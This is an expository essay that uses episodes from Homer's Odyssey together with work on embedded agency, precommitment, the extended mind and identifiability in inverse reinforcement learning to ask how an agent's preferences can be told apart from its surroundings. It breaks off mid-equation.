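# Telling an Agent's Preferences from Its Surroundings after Long Interaction

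## What has to be told apart, and why does time make it harder?

People often infer what an agent wants from what it regularly does. This is risky when the agent has lived in one place for a long time, because the pattern may come from what the agent wants, from how the place works, or from years in which each has shaped the other. Someone on shore who sees Odysseus's ship hold a steady course for Ithaca can't tell from its course alone which explanation is right. Odysseus may be steering there because he wants to get home. The wind and the shape of the hull may be carrying the ship there whatever he wants. Or he may have spent years picking the crew and setting up the rigging, so that the ship now keeps its course with little steering.

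A voyage in Homer's *Odyssey* illustrates most of these possibilities. In Samuel Butler's 1900 translation, Aeolus, the keeper of the winds, shuts every wind except the west wind in an ox-hide sack. Odysseus then sails for nine days and nights without letting go of the rudder. (In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he holds the sheet, the rope that trims the sail.) On the tenth day, with Ithaca in sight, he falls asleep. The crew open the sack to look for gold, and the storm blows the fleet back to Aeolus.

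Later the Phaeacians, a seafaring people, take Odysseus home, and Homer has their ship hold steadily to its course while he sleeps the whole way. The destination is the same as before, but he does nothing to steer. According to another passage on the Perseus site, Phaeacian ships have no pilots or steering-oars and find their way by understanding the minds of men. Somebody's wish would then still be among the causes of the ship's course, though perhaps not his. The gods may also be a cause. Dickinson College Commentaries, an online guide to classical texts, connects the bagged winds with Athena's control over the whole return, and quotes Zeus reminding her that she planned it herself.

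### The terms

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour we explain by what it is trying to bring about. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes several older definitions that come close to this. Maes (1993) defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals, and Russell and Norvig (1995) as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996) added that an agent is within its environment and part of it. Much of the difficulty in telling an agent's preferences from its surroundings comes from its being part of them.

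The *environment*, or surroundings, is everything that the chosen description places outside the agent, and the *boundary* is the line it draws between the two. A person's environment starts where the person ends, perhaps at the skin, but it has no clear far edge, as *Lifeworld Analysis* points out. The environment also differs from one agent to the next. Odysseus's environment includes his rowers, and each rower's includes Odysseus. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on agents that learn from reward, treats the division as specific to each agent and places other agents and their habits in the environment of the one being studied.

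The signals that an agent and its environment exchange are not enough to determine which of the two is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines both by the signals they send each other, and observes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifying an agent always depends partly on the observer, who has to choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a test for real goals and a standard for what counts as adapting. In the paper's example, an observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees, and needs some extra principle to call that description empty. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later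 work.

A *preference* is an agent's ranking of outcomes, which its choices serve; a simple preference is a *goal*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A *regularity* is a stable pattern in what agent and environment do together. All three appear in the raft episode in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus's preference is to return home to Ithaca. He tells the nymph Calypso that he longs for this every day, even though she offers him immortality if he stays. His policy, which Calypso gave him, is to steer his raft with the constellation of the Bear on his left. The regularity is the raft's seventeen-day track across the sea. A merchant with no interest in Ithaca could have followed the same policy and left the same track. Then Poseidon wrecks the raft and Odysseus loses his steering-oar, but a north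 wind sent by Athena drives him for two more days towards the land of the Phaeacians, where the raft had been heading.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

One way to keep agent and surroundings apart is to build the separation into the theory. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their world, explain it through a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He has to think about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. AIXI chooses its action at step $k$ in the same spirit:

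$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$ stands for actions, $o$ for observations, $r$ for rewards and $m$ for the last step. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment. The rightmost sum includes every program that prints exactly the given observations and rewards when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the agent's actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may send back and pick the best action at each later step, working back to the action to take now.

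The agent enters this formula only as the source of the actions. The environments are computable and AIXI is not, so no program $q$ can contain the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy. In a dualistic model, the source of a regularity is therefore clear by construction, since the policy supplies the actions and the program supplies everything else. The model does not fit Odysseus, who falls asleep after nine days at the rudder and so cannot keep following a fixed policy.

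Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. They list what sets such an *embedded agent* apart, and warn that the items overlap: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Which action Emmy takes is therefore one more fact about the environment, and this does strange things to the idea of choosing. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and the probability of any result $B$ given $A$ comes out as

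$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\,\&\,A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

An agent can fail to work out what would follow from an action it never takes. Suppose an agent that decides by searching for proofs can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It may take the five because it can prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing". In logic that sentence is true, because the agent does not take the ten. (The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.) More thinking does not remove the error, and experience may not either, since the agent never tries taking the ten.

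*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment with a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions, and treats those actions as evidence about its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter examine a simpler version, in which a single predictor models the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. They prove that for some sequences of actions, this predictor fails to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next perception. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. The sequences that cause the failure are worst cases, and nobody knows whether such an agent would ever produce one. Still, the result matters to anyone who starts from a merged record of an agent and its surroundings, because what they can learn about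 the surroundings can depend on how the agent acted.

### What a long shared history changes

Although more observation normally reduces doubt, time spent in one place makes an agent's preferences harder to tell from its surroundings, because the agent and the place change each other and the days become more alike.

**The agent reshapes its surroundings.** A cook who has worked in the same kitchen for ten years long ago hung a small pan beside the stove because she likes using it. A visitor who sees her reach for it every morning concludes that she uses it because it is close. That explains each morning's movement, but misses the preference that led her to hang the pan there. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) argues that in the standard model an agent can only discover how its environment behaves and respond, not change it. That seems too strong for the pan, since one of the programs AIXI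 uses to model its environment could easily track where a pan hangs. The objection is fairer for changes to the agent itself or to the channels through which it sees and acts.

**The surroundings reshape the agent.** A man's office kitchen has stocked only tea for ten years, and he now orders tea in cafés as well. At first he drank tea because the kitchen had nothing else, but he has since acquired a taste for it. A fixed policy can't represent this change. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) offers a way to describe it by grouping the states of the environment according to their influence on the agent's next internal state, so that two states with the same influence count as one. When the model looks more steps ahead, the groups become finer. A kitchen with coffee and a kitchen without it might then have the same effect on the man after a day but different effects after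 ten years. The kitchen's influence becomes detectable over time, but by then it is part of his own preferences.

**A settled routine removes the variation an observer could learn from.** Suppose a commuter takes the 7:40 train every weekday. She may like early starts, or the 8:10 may miss her connection. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that she takes the 7:40 on a given day under the first and second explanations. If the days are treated as independent, seeing her take it on $n$ days multiplies the odds between the explanations by $(p_1/p_2)^n$. When both explanations make the 7:40 practically certain, that factor stays close to 1 even after ten years. A single morning when the connection waits for the 8:10 would provide more evidence. If the explanations gave her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of taking the 7:40 that day, seeing her on it would shift the odds ninefold toward the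 first explanation.

The observer also faces Emmy's division by zero, because the commuter never takes the 8:10. The share of 8:10 mornings on which she arrives late is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Her routine may also rest on a mistaken belief, such as that the 8:10 is always full, which she doesn't correct because she never takes it. In that case, the pattern comes from neither her tastes nor the timetable.

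When an agent and its surroundings both stay the same, watching for longer adds little evidence about what each contributes. In the *Odyssey*, Aeolus shuts the other winds in a sack, and for nine days one wind blows while Odysseus steers. Those nine days amount to little more than one observation. Then Odysseus falls asleep and the sack is opened on the same day, so we learn very little even from the storm about what his steering had contributed. A commuter's habits limit the evidence in the same way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes learning by observation from learning by intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system, and it lists the wind among the natural variations already at work in an environment. An observer who cannot intervene has to wait for such variation, and a good routine evens out most of it.

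### Three questions that people confuse

We need to separate three questions: where the agent's body ends, what explains a regularity, and what the agent would want somewhere else. People can mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to another.

It is easy to tell Odysseus's body from his surroundings, but harder with some other agents. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) gives the example of a program written as one long series of instructions, where it may be unclear which lines are the agent and which are the environment. It suggests that we draw the boundary around parts that are relatively connected and stable. Even for Odysseus, a description of the agent need not put the boundary at the skin, and people will disagree about whether the rope that ties him to the mast is part of the agent or the environment.

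Deciding where an agent ends and its surroundings begin doesn't settle which of them explains an action. The passenger asleep on the Phaeacian ship is bounded by his skin just as the man at the rudder is, but he contributes nothing to the steering. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) traces the causes of actions in small simulated creatures, taking as given which components make up each creature. Its discussion acknowledges that a fuller account would also need a way to find those components. Where the boundary is drawn also affects how much the agent explains. If a description counts the trained crew and the chosen rigging as part of Odysseus, then the agent explains the ship's course, but if it leaves them out, much of the credit moves to the environment, even though the voyage is the same.

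What the agent would want elsewhere concerns situations that have not happened, and it can differ from the other two in either direction. The man began to drink tea because of the office kitchen, but he would still order it in another city. The Phaeacian crew explain the course to Ithaca, but their passenger wants to go there more than anyone on board. A hired helmsman could hold the rudder for the same nine days and be the whole reason the ship kept its course, yet steer for another port on another ship the following month.

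## When Odysseus has himself tied to the mast, is the rope part of him?

In Homer's story, Circe warns Odysseus that the Sirens lure sailors to their deaths by singing. He wants to hear the song and live, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the rope if he asks them to let him go. When the ship comes within earshot, he does ask, and they row on.

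The ship's path suggests that Odysseus wants to sail past the Sirens, but his struggling suggests that he wants to go to them. His earlier order explains why he is tied up and why the crew is deaf to his pleas. It also makes the boundary between him and his surroundings harder to draw. Unlike the wind, the rope is there only because of something he wanted, but it now stops him from doing what he wants.

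### A preference that reverses

Economists describe this kind of reversal with a model of present bias, in which a person counts an immediate payoff in full and multiplies every later payoff by a constant, here 0.5. Collins, in *Commitment*, a chapter of course notes on behavioural economics, applies the model to Odysseus without giving numbers. Suppose that joining the Sirens is worth 10 to him at time 1, when the ship passes them, and that survival is worth 15 at time 2. At time 0, before the ship arrives, both payoffs lie in the future:

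$$U_0(\text{Sirens})=0.5\times 10=5,\qquad U_0(\text{survival})=0.5\times 15=7.5$$

He prefers to sail past. At time 1 the song has started, but survival still lies in the future:

$$U_1(\text{Sirens})=10,\qquad U_1(\text{survival})=0.5\times 15=7.5$$

Now he would jump, although neither payoff has changed. The same reversal happens for any value of survival between 10 and 20. Above 20 he would stay aboard without a rope, and below 10 he would not want one.

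If Odysseus foresees all this at time 0, he knows that a voyage without the rope ends with the Sirens and is worth 5 to him, while a voyage with it is worth 7.5, so he would give up as much as 2.5 at time 0 to be tied up. Collins calls a person with this foresight sophisticated and a person without it naive. A naive Odysseus has the same preferences, but he gives no order and drowns. So the rope is evidence of what Odysseus believed about himself as well as what he wanted. It also shows that he wanted to hear the song, since wax in his own ears would have been just as safe.

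Odysseus arranged the rope himself, but an observer who comes aboard at time 1 sees only a man straining at it and a crew who refuse to free him, and may well take him for their prisoner. The observer is right that Odysseus wants to go to the Sirens at that moment, but wrong to treat the rope as something his surroundings imposed on him. The observer also can't tell how much Odysseus values his life, because a man with this present bias who values survival at 15 will struggle, and so will a man with no present bias who values it at 7.5. By keeping him tied, the crew would carry out the earlier wish of the man with the bias but thwart the settled wish of the man without it. Only the order given at time 0 distinguishes the two men, and the observer didn't hear it. Someone on a distant cliff who can see only the ship makes the opposite mistake and thinks that the song didn't tempt Odysseus.

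Other ways of binding oneself are even harder to observe. Collins describes a smoker who gets 5 from smoking now or 8 from better health later. The smoker halves the 8 because it comes later, and so smokes. Suppose the smoker has used stickK, a website where people stake money on keeping a resolution, and would later lose a stake worth 5 by smoking. Smoking is then worth only $5-0.5\times 5=2.5$, less than the 4 from better health, so the smoker abstains and never loses the stake. A friend who didn't know about the stake would see a person who doesn't smoke, and might conclude that cigarettes held no attraction.

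The timing of Odysseus's preferences can't by itself show that the ranking at time 0 is his real preference and the ranking at time 1 a disturbance. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson give one reason to favour the earlier ranking. They argue that if a person fails to carry out an intention and later regrets it, this suggests that in some sense the person preferred the intended action all along. But they also cite a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of pregnant women who had decided to do without pain relief. Most changed their minds once active labour began, and almost all of those who did drifted back to their original view within three months of the birth. Their preferences reversed and returned just as Odysseus's do in the model, yet Heath and Anderson remark that here one might side with the preference in the moment and suspect some self-deception in the standing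 one.

### Precommitment, with and without a rope

*Precommitment* is an action taken now to restrict one's own later choices, and the social theorist Jon Elster made Odysseus its standard example. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out Elster's definition. Let $A$ be the options a person will have later if he does nothing now, and $A'$ the options he will have if he acts. He commits himself when $A'$ is a proper subset of $A$, meaning he has removed at least one option and added none. The act of binding must also be easier and less burdensome than taking the preferred action later without it. The rope removes Odysseus's option of jumping and leaves only the option of sailing past.

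Elster's definition of preference leads him to think that something like a rope is necessary. As Verbeek reads him, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ if and only if he chooses $x$ when offered both. If Odysseus prefers the Sirens at time 1 and is free to go to them, he goes, whatever he resolved at time 0.

Verbeek objects that this gives the decision no weight. In his example, Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) is an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens. He expects his friends to call him in and expects to want to join them, so he decides beforehand to wave and keep walking. Verbeek holds that this decision can make it rational for him to go home, even though he could still go in. The philosopher Scott Shapiro tries to reach the same result by treating a genuine decision as one that removes the other option. Verbeek replies that nobody could then break a genuine decision,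 so deciding would always prevent weakness of will.

Under Elster's definition, a man who walks past an open bar shows an observer that he prefers to go home. Verbeek treats preferences as comparative judgements of value, so the man may prefer the bar as he passes it but walk on because of his plan. Unlike Odysseus's rope, the plan is not something an observer could find in the man's surroundings.

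Verbeek also explains why the earlier judgement should sometimes take priority. Ulysses has reason to distrust what he will think outside the bar, where he may make a last-minute mistake. Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky", expects to feel differently in a few years. He has no reason to distrust his older self, whose values will simply have changed, so he should not bind himself to avoid girls for life.

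### Does the rope count as willpower?

Heath and Anderson think philosophers look for the will too narrowly inside the head. They argue that people who seem to have great willpower have often arranged their lives so that they seldom need it. For example, someone might put running shoes in front of the coffee maker, close the email program, or take on a deadline so that somebody else will complain. Heath and Anderson call this *distributed willpower* because the person's self-control comes from more than one place. They treat Odysseus's order to his sailors as the classic case of handing some of that control to other people.

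On this view, self-discipline belongs to a person in a particular context. Heath and Anderson point to students in their first years at college, who put off work much more than the general public does, although this is weak evidence of how they work elsewhere. Heath and Anderson attribute the delay to losing the supports the students had at home, such as a usual place to study and watchful parents. Odysseus has self-control on a ship with a loyal crew and a rope, but he might have none alone on a raft.

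Fabio Paglieri, in *Ulysses’ will*, considers external constraints a proper form of self-control but disagrees with calling them willpower. Vierkant (2014) explains the difference in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will*. Willpower is like a muscle in that using it takes effort, it tires, and training strengthens it. Once tied, a rope takes no effort and holds against any temptation, and there is no point in practising being tied up. A person who resists by willpower also stays in control throughout, whereas Odysseus can't free himself even if the ship starts to sink.

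Vierkant accepts that these differences defeat Heath and Anderson's argument, but he has another argument for the same conclusion. He starts from Richard Holton's theory that willpower is the work of maintaining a resolution by refusing to reconsider it. A woman drives to the pub, having resolved to stay within the legal alcohol limit. After a drink or two, she starts to notice that the roads are quiet and that home isn't far. If she weighs these points, she will probably order another drink, so she keeps herself from weighing them. Vierkant concludes that in willpower, one part of a person ties another. The woman acts on her own mind so that it can't reconsider, much as Odysseus acts on his body so that it can't jump. Vierkant infers that the will is always extended, because it always acts on something distinct from the agent exercising it, even when that thing is inside the skull.

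Whether the rope is part of Odysseus depends on how closely a refusal to reconsider resembles a knot. Holton holds that a person keeping a resolution could still think again if urgent new information arrived. Vierkant (2015), in *Is Willpower Just Another Way of Tying Oneself to the Mast?*, admits that Holton may not accept his reading. A knot can't respond to new information, but the crew can, since even with wax in their ears they can see water coming over the side. The rope and the crew together are therefore closer to Holton's idea of willpower than the rope alone. Vierkant derives a test from his disagreement with Holton. If Vierkant is right, someone who resists a buffet by treating it as a puzzle should tire the mental muscle. If Holton is right, they should not, because he doesn't count such tricks as willpower.

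Paglieri's analysis treats the mast as a game whose players are the same self at different times, each with limited control over how it continues. Odysseus at time 0 moves first and decides whether his later self will have a move. With the numbers above, the earlier self gets 5 if he stays free, because his later self jumps, and 7.5 if he has himself tied up, because his later self can then do nothing. The rope is an instrument for the earlier self and an obstacle in the later self's surroundings, so whether it is part of the agent depends on which Odysseus the observer is describing.

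Paglieri uses the game to explain why paying in advance often fails as a precommitment. Suppose Odysseus hands over some gold at time 0 instead of asking for a rope. The gold is gone whatever he does next, so at time 1 he still compares 10 with 7.5 and jumps. Paglieri's remedy is a conditional refund, in which the crew returns the gold at time 2 if Odysseus stays aboard. He counts the refund's value $r$ at half, so he stays when $7.5+0.5r>10$, that is, when the gold is worth more than 5.

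Paglieri also proposes judging such choices by their expected utility to all the temporal selves taken together. One simple way to do this is to add up the utilities each self assigns to each outcome. The Odysseus who gives the order and the Odysseus who struggles each assign 7.5 to sailing past, while one assigns 5 to jumping and the other assigns 10, so both outcomes total 15. The Odysseus of time 2, who exists only if the ship sails past, breaks the tie.

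### Otto's notebook

The argument about extended willpower draws on an older one about memory and belief. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit a slot. Rotating a shape in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that when a part of the world does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part belongs to the cognitive process. Philosophers call this the *parity principle*.

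Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from mental processes to beliefs, which Gertler calls the more contentious step. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto's whose notebook says "51st Street" would have a different belief, although the two men are identical from the skin inwards.

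Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to every object within reach, and they list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when its information is relevant, he can get at that information easily, and he accepts it automatically. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past, although they doubt whether belief requires this.

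Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that connecting a thing to a mind doesn't make it part of that mind. They call the assumption that it does the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Nerve cells connect to the muscles they control but aren't part of them. They argue that to know whether something is part of a mind, we need to know what kind of process goes on in it. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning, unlike that of the word "dog", doesn't come from convention. As far as the evidence shows, they say, such processing happens only in brains. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

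Adams and Aizawa mock the extended mind by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that somebody had coupled it to a mathematician. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet nobody concludes that the neuron is no part of the monkey's mind. He argues that the right kind of connection makes an object part of a larger system that thinks, even if the object doesn't think by itself. This answers the objection about the pencil, but leaves open how finely we should compare a notebook with a memory. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that such appeals to parity either let too much into the mind or end in deadlock over how much detail the comparison should include.

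### From memory to preference

The rope meets only one of Clark and Chalmers's criteria. Odysseus needs it for one short stretch of sea, so it is not a constant presence in his life. It holds no information for him to consult. He begs the crew to untie it, so he does not accept it automatically. He did agree to it beforehand, but that is the one criterion whose importance Clark and Chalmers doubt.

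The parity principle gives a similar answer. If a cramp locked Odysseus's legs whenever he tried to jump, it would restrain him from inside his body as the rope does from outside, but nobody would call the cramp part of what he wants. If he had brought it on deliberately, we might call it part of his self-control.

A note that ranks things is a better candidate for an extended preference. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even a desire. Suppose Otto has written in his notebook that he likes lamb best, and somebody changes "lamb" to "fish". Otto orders the fish, eats it and doesn't enjoy it. The notebook guided his choice but didn't determine what he would enjoy, which suggests that it held a belief about his preference rather than the preference itself. If he stopped minding and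 went on ordering fish for years, the case would be less clear.

The objection from coupling carries over to preference more easily. Odysseus's preference caused the rope to be there, but a cause and its effect needn't be part of each other. Clark's reply supports counting the rope only if we ask about a larger system. Odysseus, the rope and the crew do sail past the Sirens together. But the crew have their own minds and also want to live, so the ship's course is evidence of their preferences too.

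Neither argument for an extended will applies to preferences. Heath and Anderson show that surroundings can help a person act on a preference ranking, and in their model a person who gives in is still following their preferences at that moment. Vierkant distinguishes deliberately controlling one's mind from forming judgements and intentions, and says his argument would be unaffected if the forming happened only inside the skull. Even if both arguments are right about the rope's role in Odysseus's self-control, what he prefers is a separate question.

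### A disposition at the intersection

Some economists use "preference" to mean a pattern of choice and make no claim about the mind. Vredenburgh (2023) defends this usage in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*. She defines a dispositional preference as a simple behavioural rule that leads to the same choice across a particular type of context. Critics such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman object that such a rule only describes choices, and that causing a choice requires mental states. Vredenburgh replies that the rule can explain behaviour if changing it would change the outcome.

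Vredenburgh's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents from two groups live on a grid, and each moves when the share of neighbours from its own group falls below a threshold. When the groups are about equal in size, the pattern stays random if the threshold is below one third and becomes segregated if it is higher. Agents may follow the rule out of hostility to the other group, or because they like a mixed neighbourhood as long as 40 per cent of it is from their own group. The pattern depends on the rule, so Vredenburgh thinks the rule explains segregation better than any one of these motives.

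She also argues that a disposition can lie at the intersection of an agent and its environment. Her example is Herbert Simon's ant, which takes a winding path home across a beach. Simon attributed the path's complexity to the surface of the beach rather than to the ant. Vredenburgh reads this in two ways. Scientists may be unable to separate the ant's contribution from the beach's, or the beach may constrain the ant so tightly that, given its goal, its psychology makes no difference. Both are more likely where people have designed their surroundings to help them reach their goals. In financial markets, for instance, prices carry information that no single trader has to hold in mind.

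Odysseus's ship fits much of this description. It holds its course past the Sirens because of the rope, the wax and Odysseus's order together. Without the rope he would jump, without the wax the crew would follow the song, and without the order nobody would have tied him up or ignored his pleas to be released. No calculation could divide the credit for the ship's course between Odysseus and his surroundings.

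It's less clear that this joint disposition is a preference, even in Vredenburgh's sense, because at time 1 Odysseus has nothing to choose between. Under Paul Samuelson's 1938 rule for such preferences, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods reveals a preference for it only over other bundles that were available. Odysseus makes such a choice at time 0, when he could have stayed untied. The cook who hung her favourite pan beside the stove is a better example of a joint disposition, since every morning she could still reach for another pan.

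Vredenburgh's claim is about what explains behaviour, mainly patterns across many people. She allows that facts about a person's mind often explain more about that person's choice of one option, because they also cover choices among new options. A joint disposition also lasts only as long as the arrangement that produces it. Without a rope on board, the ship would have had no such disposition, but Odysseus would still have ranked survival above the Sirens at time 0.

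## Can behaviour alone show which regularities are goals?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the formal version of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which expresses preferences by assigning a number to each situation and action, and the agent looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer has the policy and looks for a reward function that would have produced it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed using this to copy a skilled performer and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

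Ng and Russell also described the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy then does equally well. To choose among the others, they suggest favouring a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives the observer an answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the agent's preferences are so clear-cut.

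### Desire and wind

Suppose that Odysseus steers either west or east each day, and that he steers west on 88 per cent of days. The log-odds of his steering west, which are the natural logarithm of 0.88 divided by 0.12, are about 2. Let his desire to go west contribute $u$ to this figure, and let the wind, which makes steering west easier, contribute $w$. If the two contributions add up, then

$$u+w=2.$$

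He may want to go west and get no help from the wind ($u=2$, $w=0$), or he may not care where he goes and take the easier course ($u=0$, $w=2$). He may even want to go west so much that he usually does so against the wind ($u=3$, $w=-1$). All of these fit equally well.

Watching for longer doesn't help separate the agent's preferences from the effects of its surroundings. If the days are independent, ten years of daily observations give the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.05, but the log-odds are the sum of both influences, and the observations don't show how much each contributes.

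Now suppose the observer knows that the wind has reversed, and sees Odysseus steer west on only half the days. The log-odds are now 0, so

$$u-w=0,$$

and both $u$ and $w$ equal 1. In a calm, he would steer west on about 73 per cent of days.

This solution depends on two assumptions. The first is that the new wind is as strong as the old one. If it is only half as strong, the second equation becomes $u-0.5w=0$, which gives $u=2/3$ and $w=4/3$, so the observer needs to measure the wind separately. The second assumption is that Odysseus wants to go west as much as he did before. If his desire changed along with the wind, the second equation has a new unknown, and the two equations no longer determine $u$ and $w$.

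In a place with one prevailing wind, the observer never gets the second equation, and a small change in the wind helps little. Suppose the true values are $u=w=1$ and the wind weakens by a tenth. The observer must then estimate $w$ from a difference of $0.1w$ between two log-odds, so any error in that difference becomes ten times as large in the estimate of $w$. Ten years of observation under each wind would still leave $w$ uncertain by about 0.7, whereas a hundred days under each of two opposite winds would leave it uncertain by about 0.2.

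### Liking the voyage or wanting to arrive

An observer can mistake the wind's effect on an agent for the agent's desire. The observer may also be unable to tell whether the agent chose an action for its own sake or for its consequences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much ambiguity this second problem leaves about the agent's preferences.

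They study agents whose choices are slightly random. Such an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and a number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. It takes better actions more often but never rules one out entirely. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of each later step. If $v(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, counting everything that the agent can expect from then on, its policy is

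$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-v(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. Rearranging this gives the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The observer can learn $\pi$ by watching, but not $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that for any $v$, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its values. They also explain the result by counting. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward function has $nk$ unknowns, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent equations, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns free, one for each situation.

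Watching a commuter who never takes the 8:10 doesn't show what would happen if she did. But an entropy-regularised agent tries every action sooner or later. If it can also get from any situation to any other, an observer who watches long enough will learn both its policy and how its environment works, though even knowing both doesn't determine the agent's reward.

Suppose that steering west takes Odysseus to Ithaca, where he stays, and that steering east keeps him at sea. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. He again steers west 88 per cent of the time, so subtracting the formula for east from the formula for west gives

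$$r(\text{west})-r(\text{east})=2-0.9\,[v(\text{Ithaca})-v(\text{sea})].$$

If Ithaca is worth no more to him than the sea, he must enjoy steering west for its own sake, by a margin of 2. If Ithaca is worth 2.22 more, the margin is 0, and he steers west only to get there. If Ithaca is worth 5 more, the margin is $-2.5$, so he dislikes steering west and puts up with it to get home.

Several popular methods rely on assumptions that implicitly select one of these three men. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating $v$ as constant, and so assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead. In this example, that assumption selects the man who enjoys steering west and has no particular interest in Ithaca.

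An observer who only wants to predict what Odysseus will do on this sea can use any of the three reward functions, because they all yield the same policy there, though they yield different policies elsewhere. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to the old rules will fail under a new government policy.

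### When a second environment settles it

Suppose the three men are on a ship under tow, where they can turn the rudder but can't affect where they end up. Whatever they expect from the future is now the same for both actions, so it cancels out, and the log-odds of turning west equal the difference in immediate reward. The man who enjoys steering west still does it 88 per cent of the time. The man who cares only about Ithaca does it half the time, and the man who dislikes steering west does it about 8 per cent of the time.

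A change in patience can also separate them. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the man who enjoys steering west still does so 88 per cent of the time, while the man who cares only about Ithaca drops to about 74 per cent, because his future time there counts for less.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations can fix the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. The agent, or two agents with the same reward function, must act under different discount factors or in environments that work differently. The two cases must also be different enough. To test this, take any function $x$ of the situation in the first case and any function $\tilde{x}$ in the second, and ask whether

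$$x(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x(s')]=\tilde{x}(s)-\tilde{\gamma}\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde{x}(s')]$$

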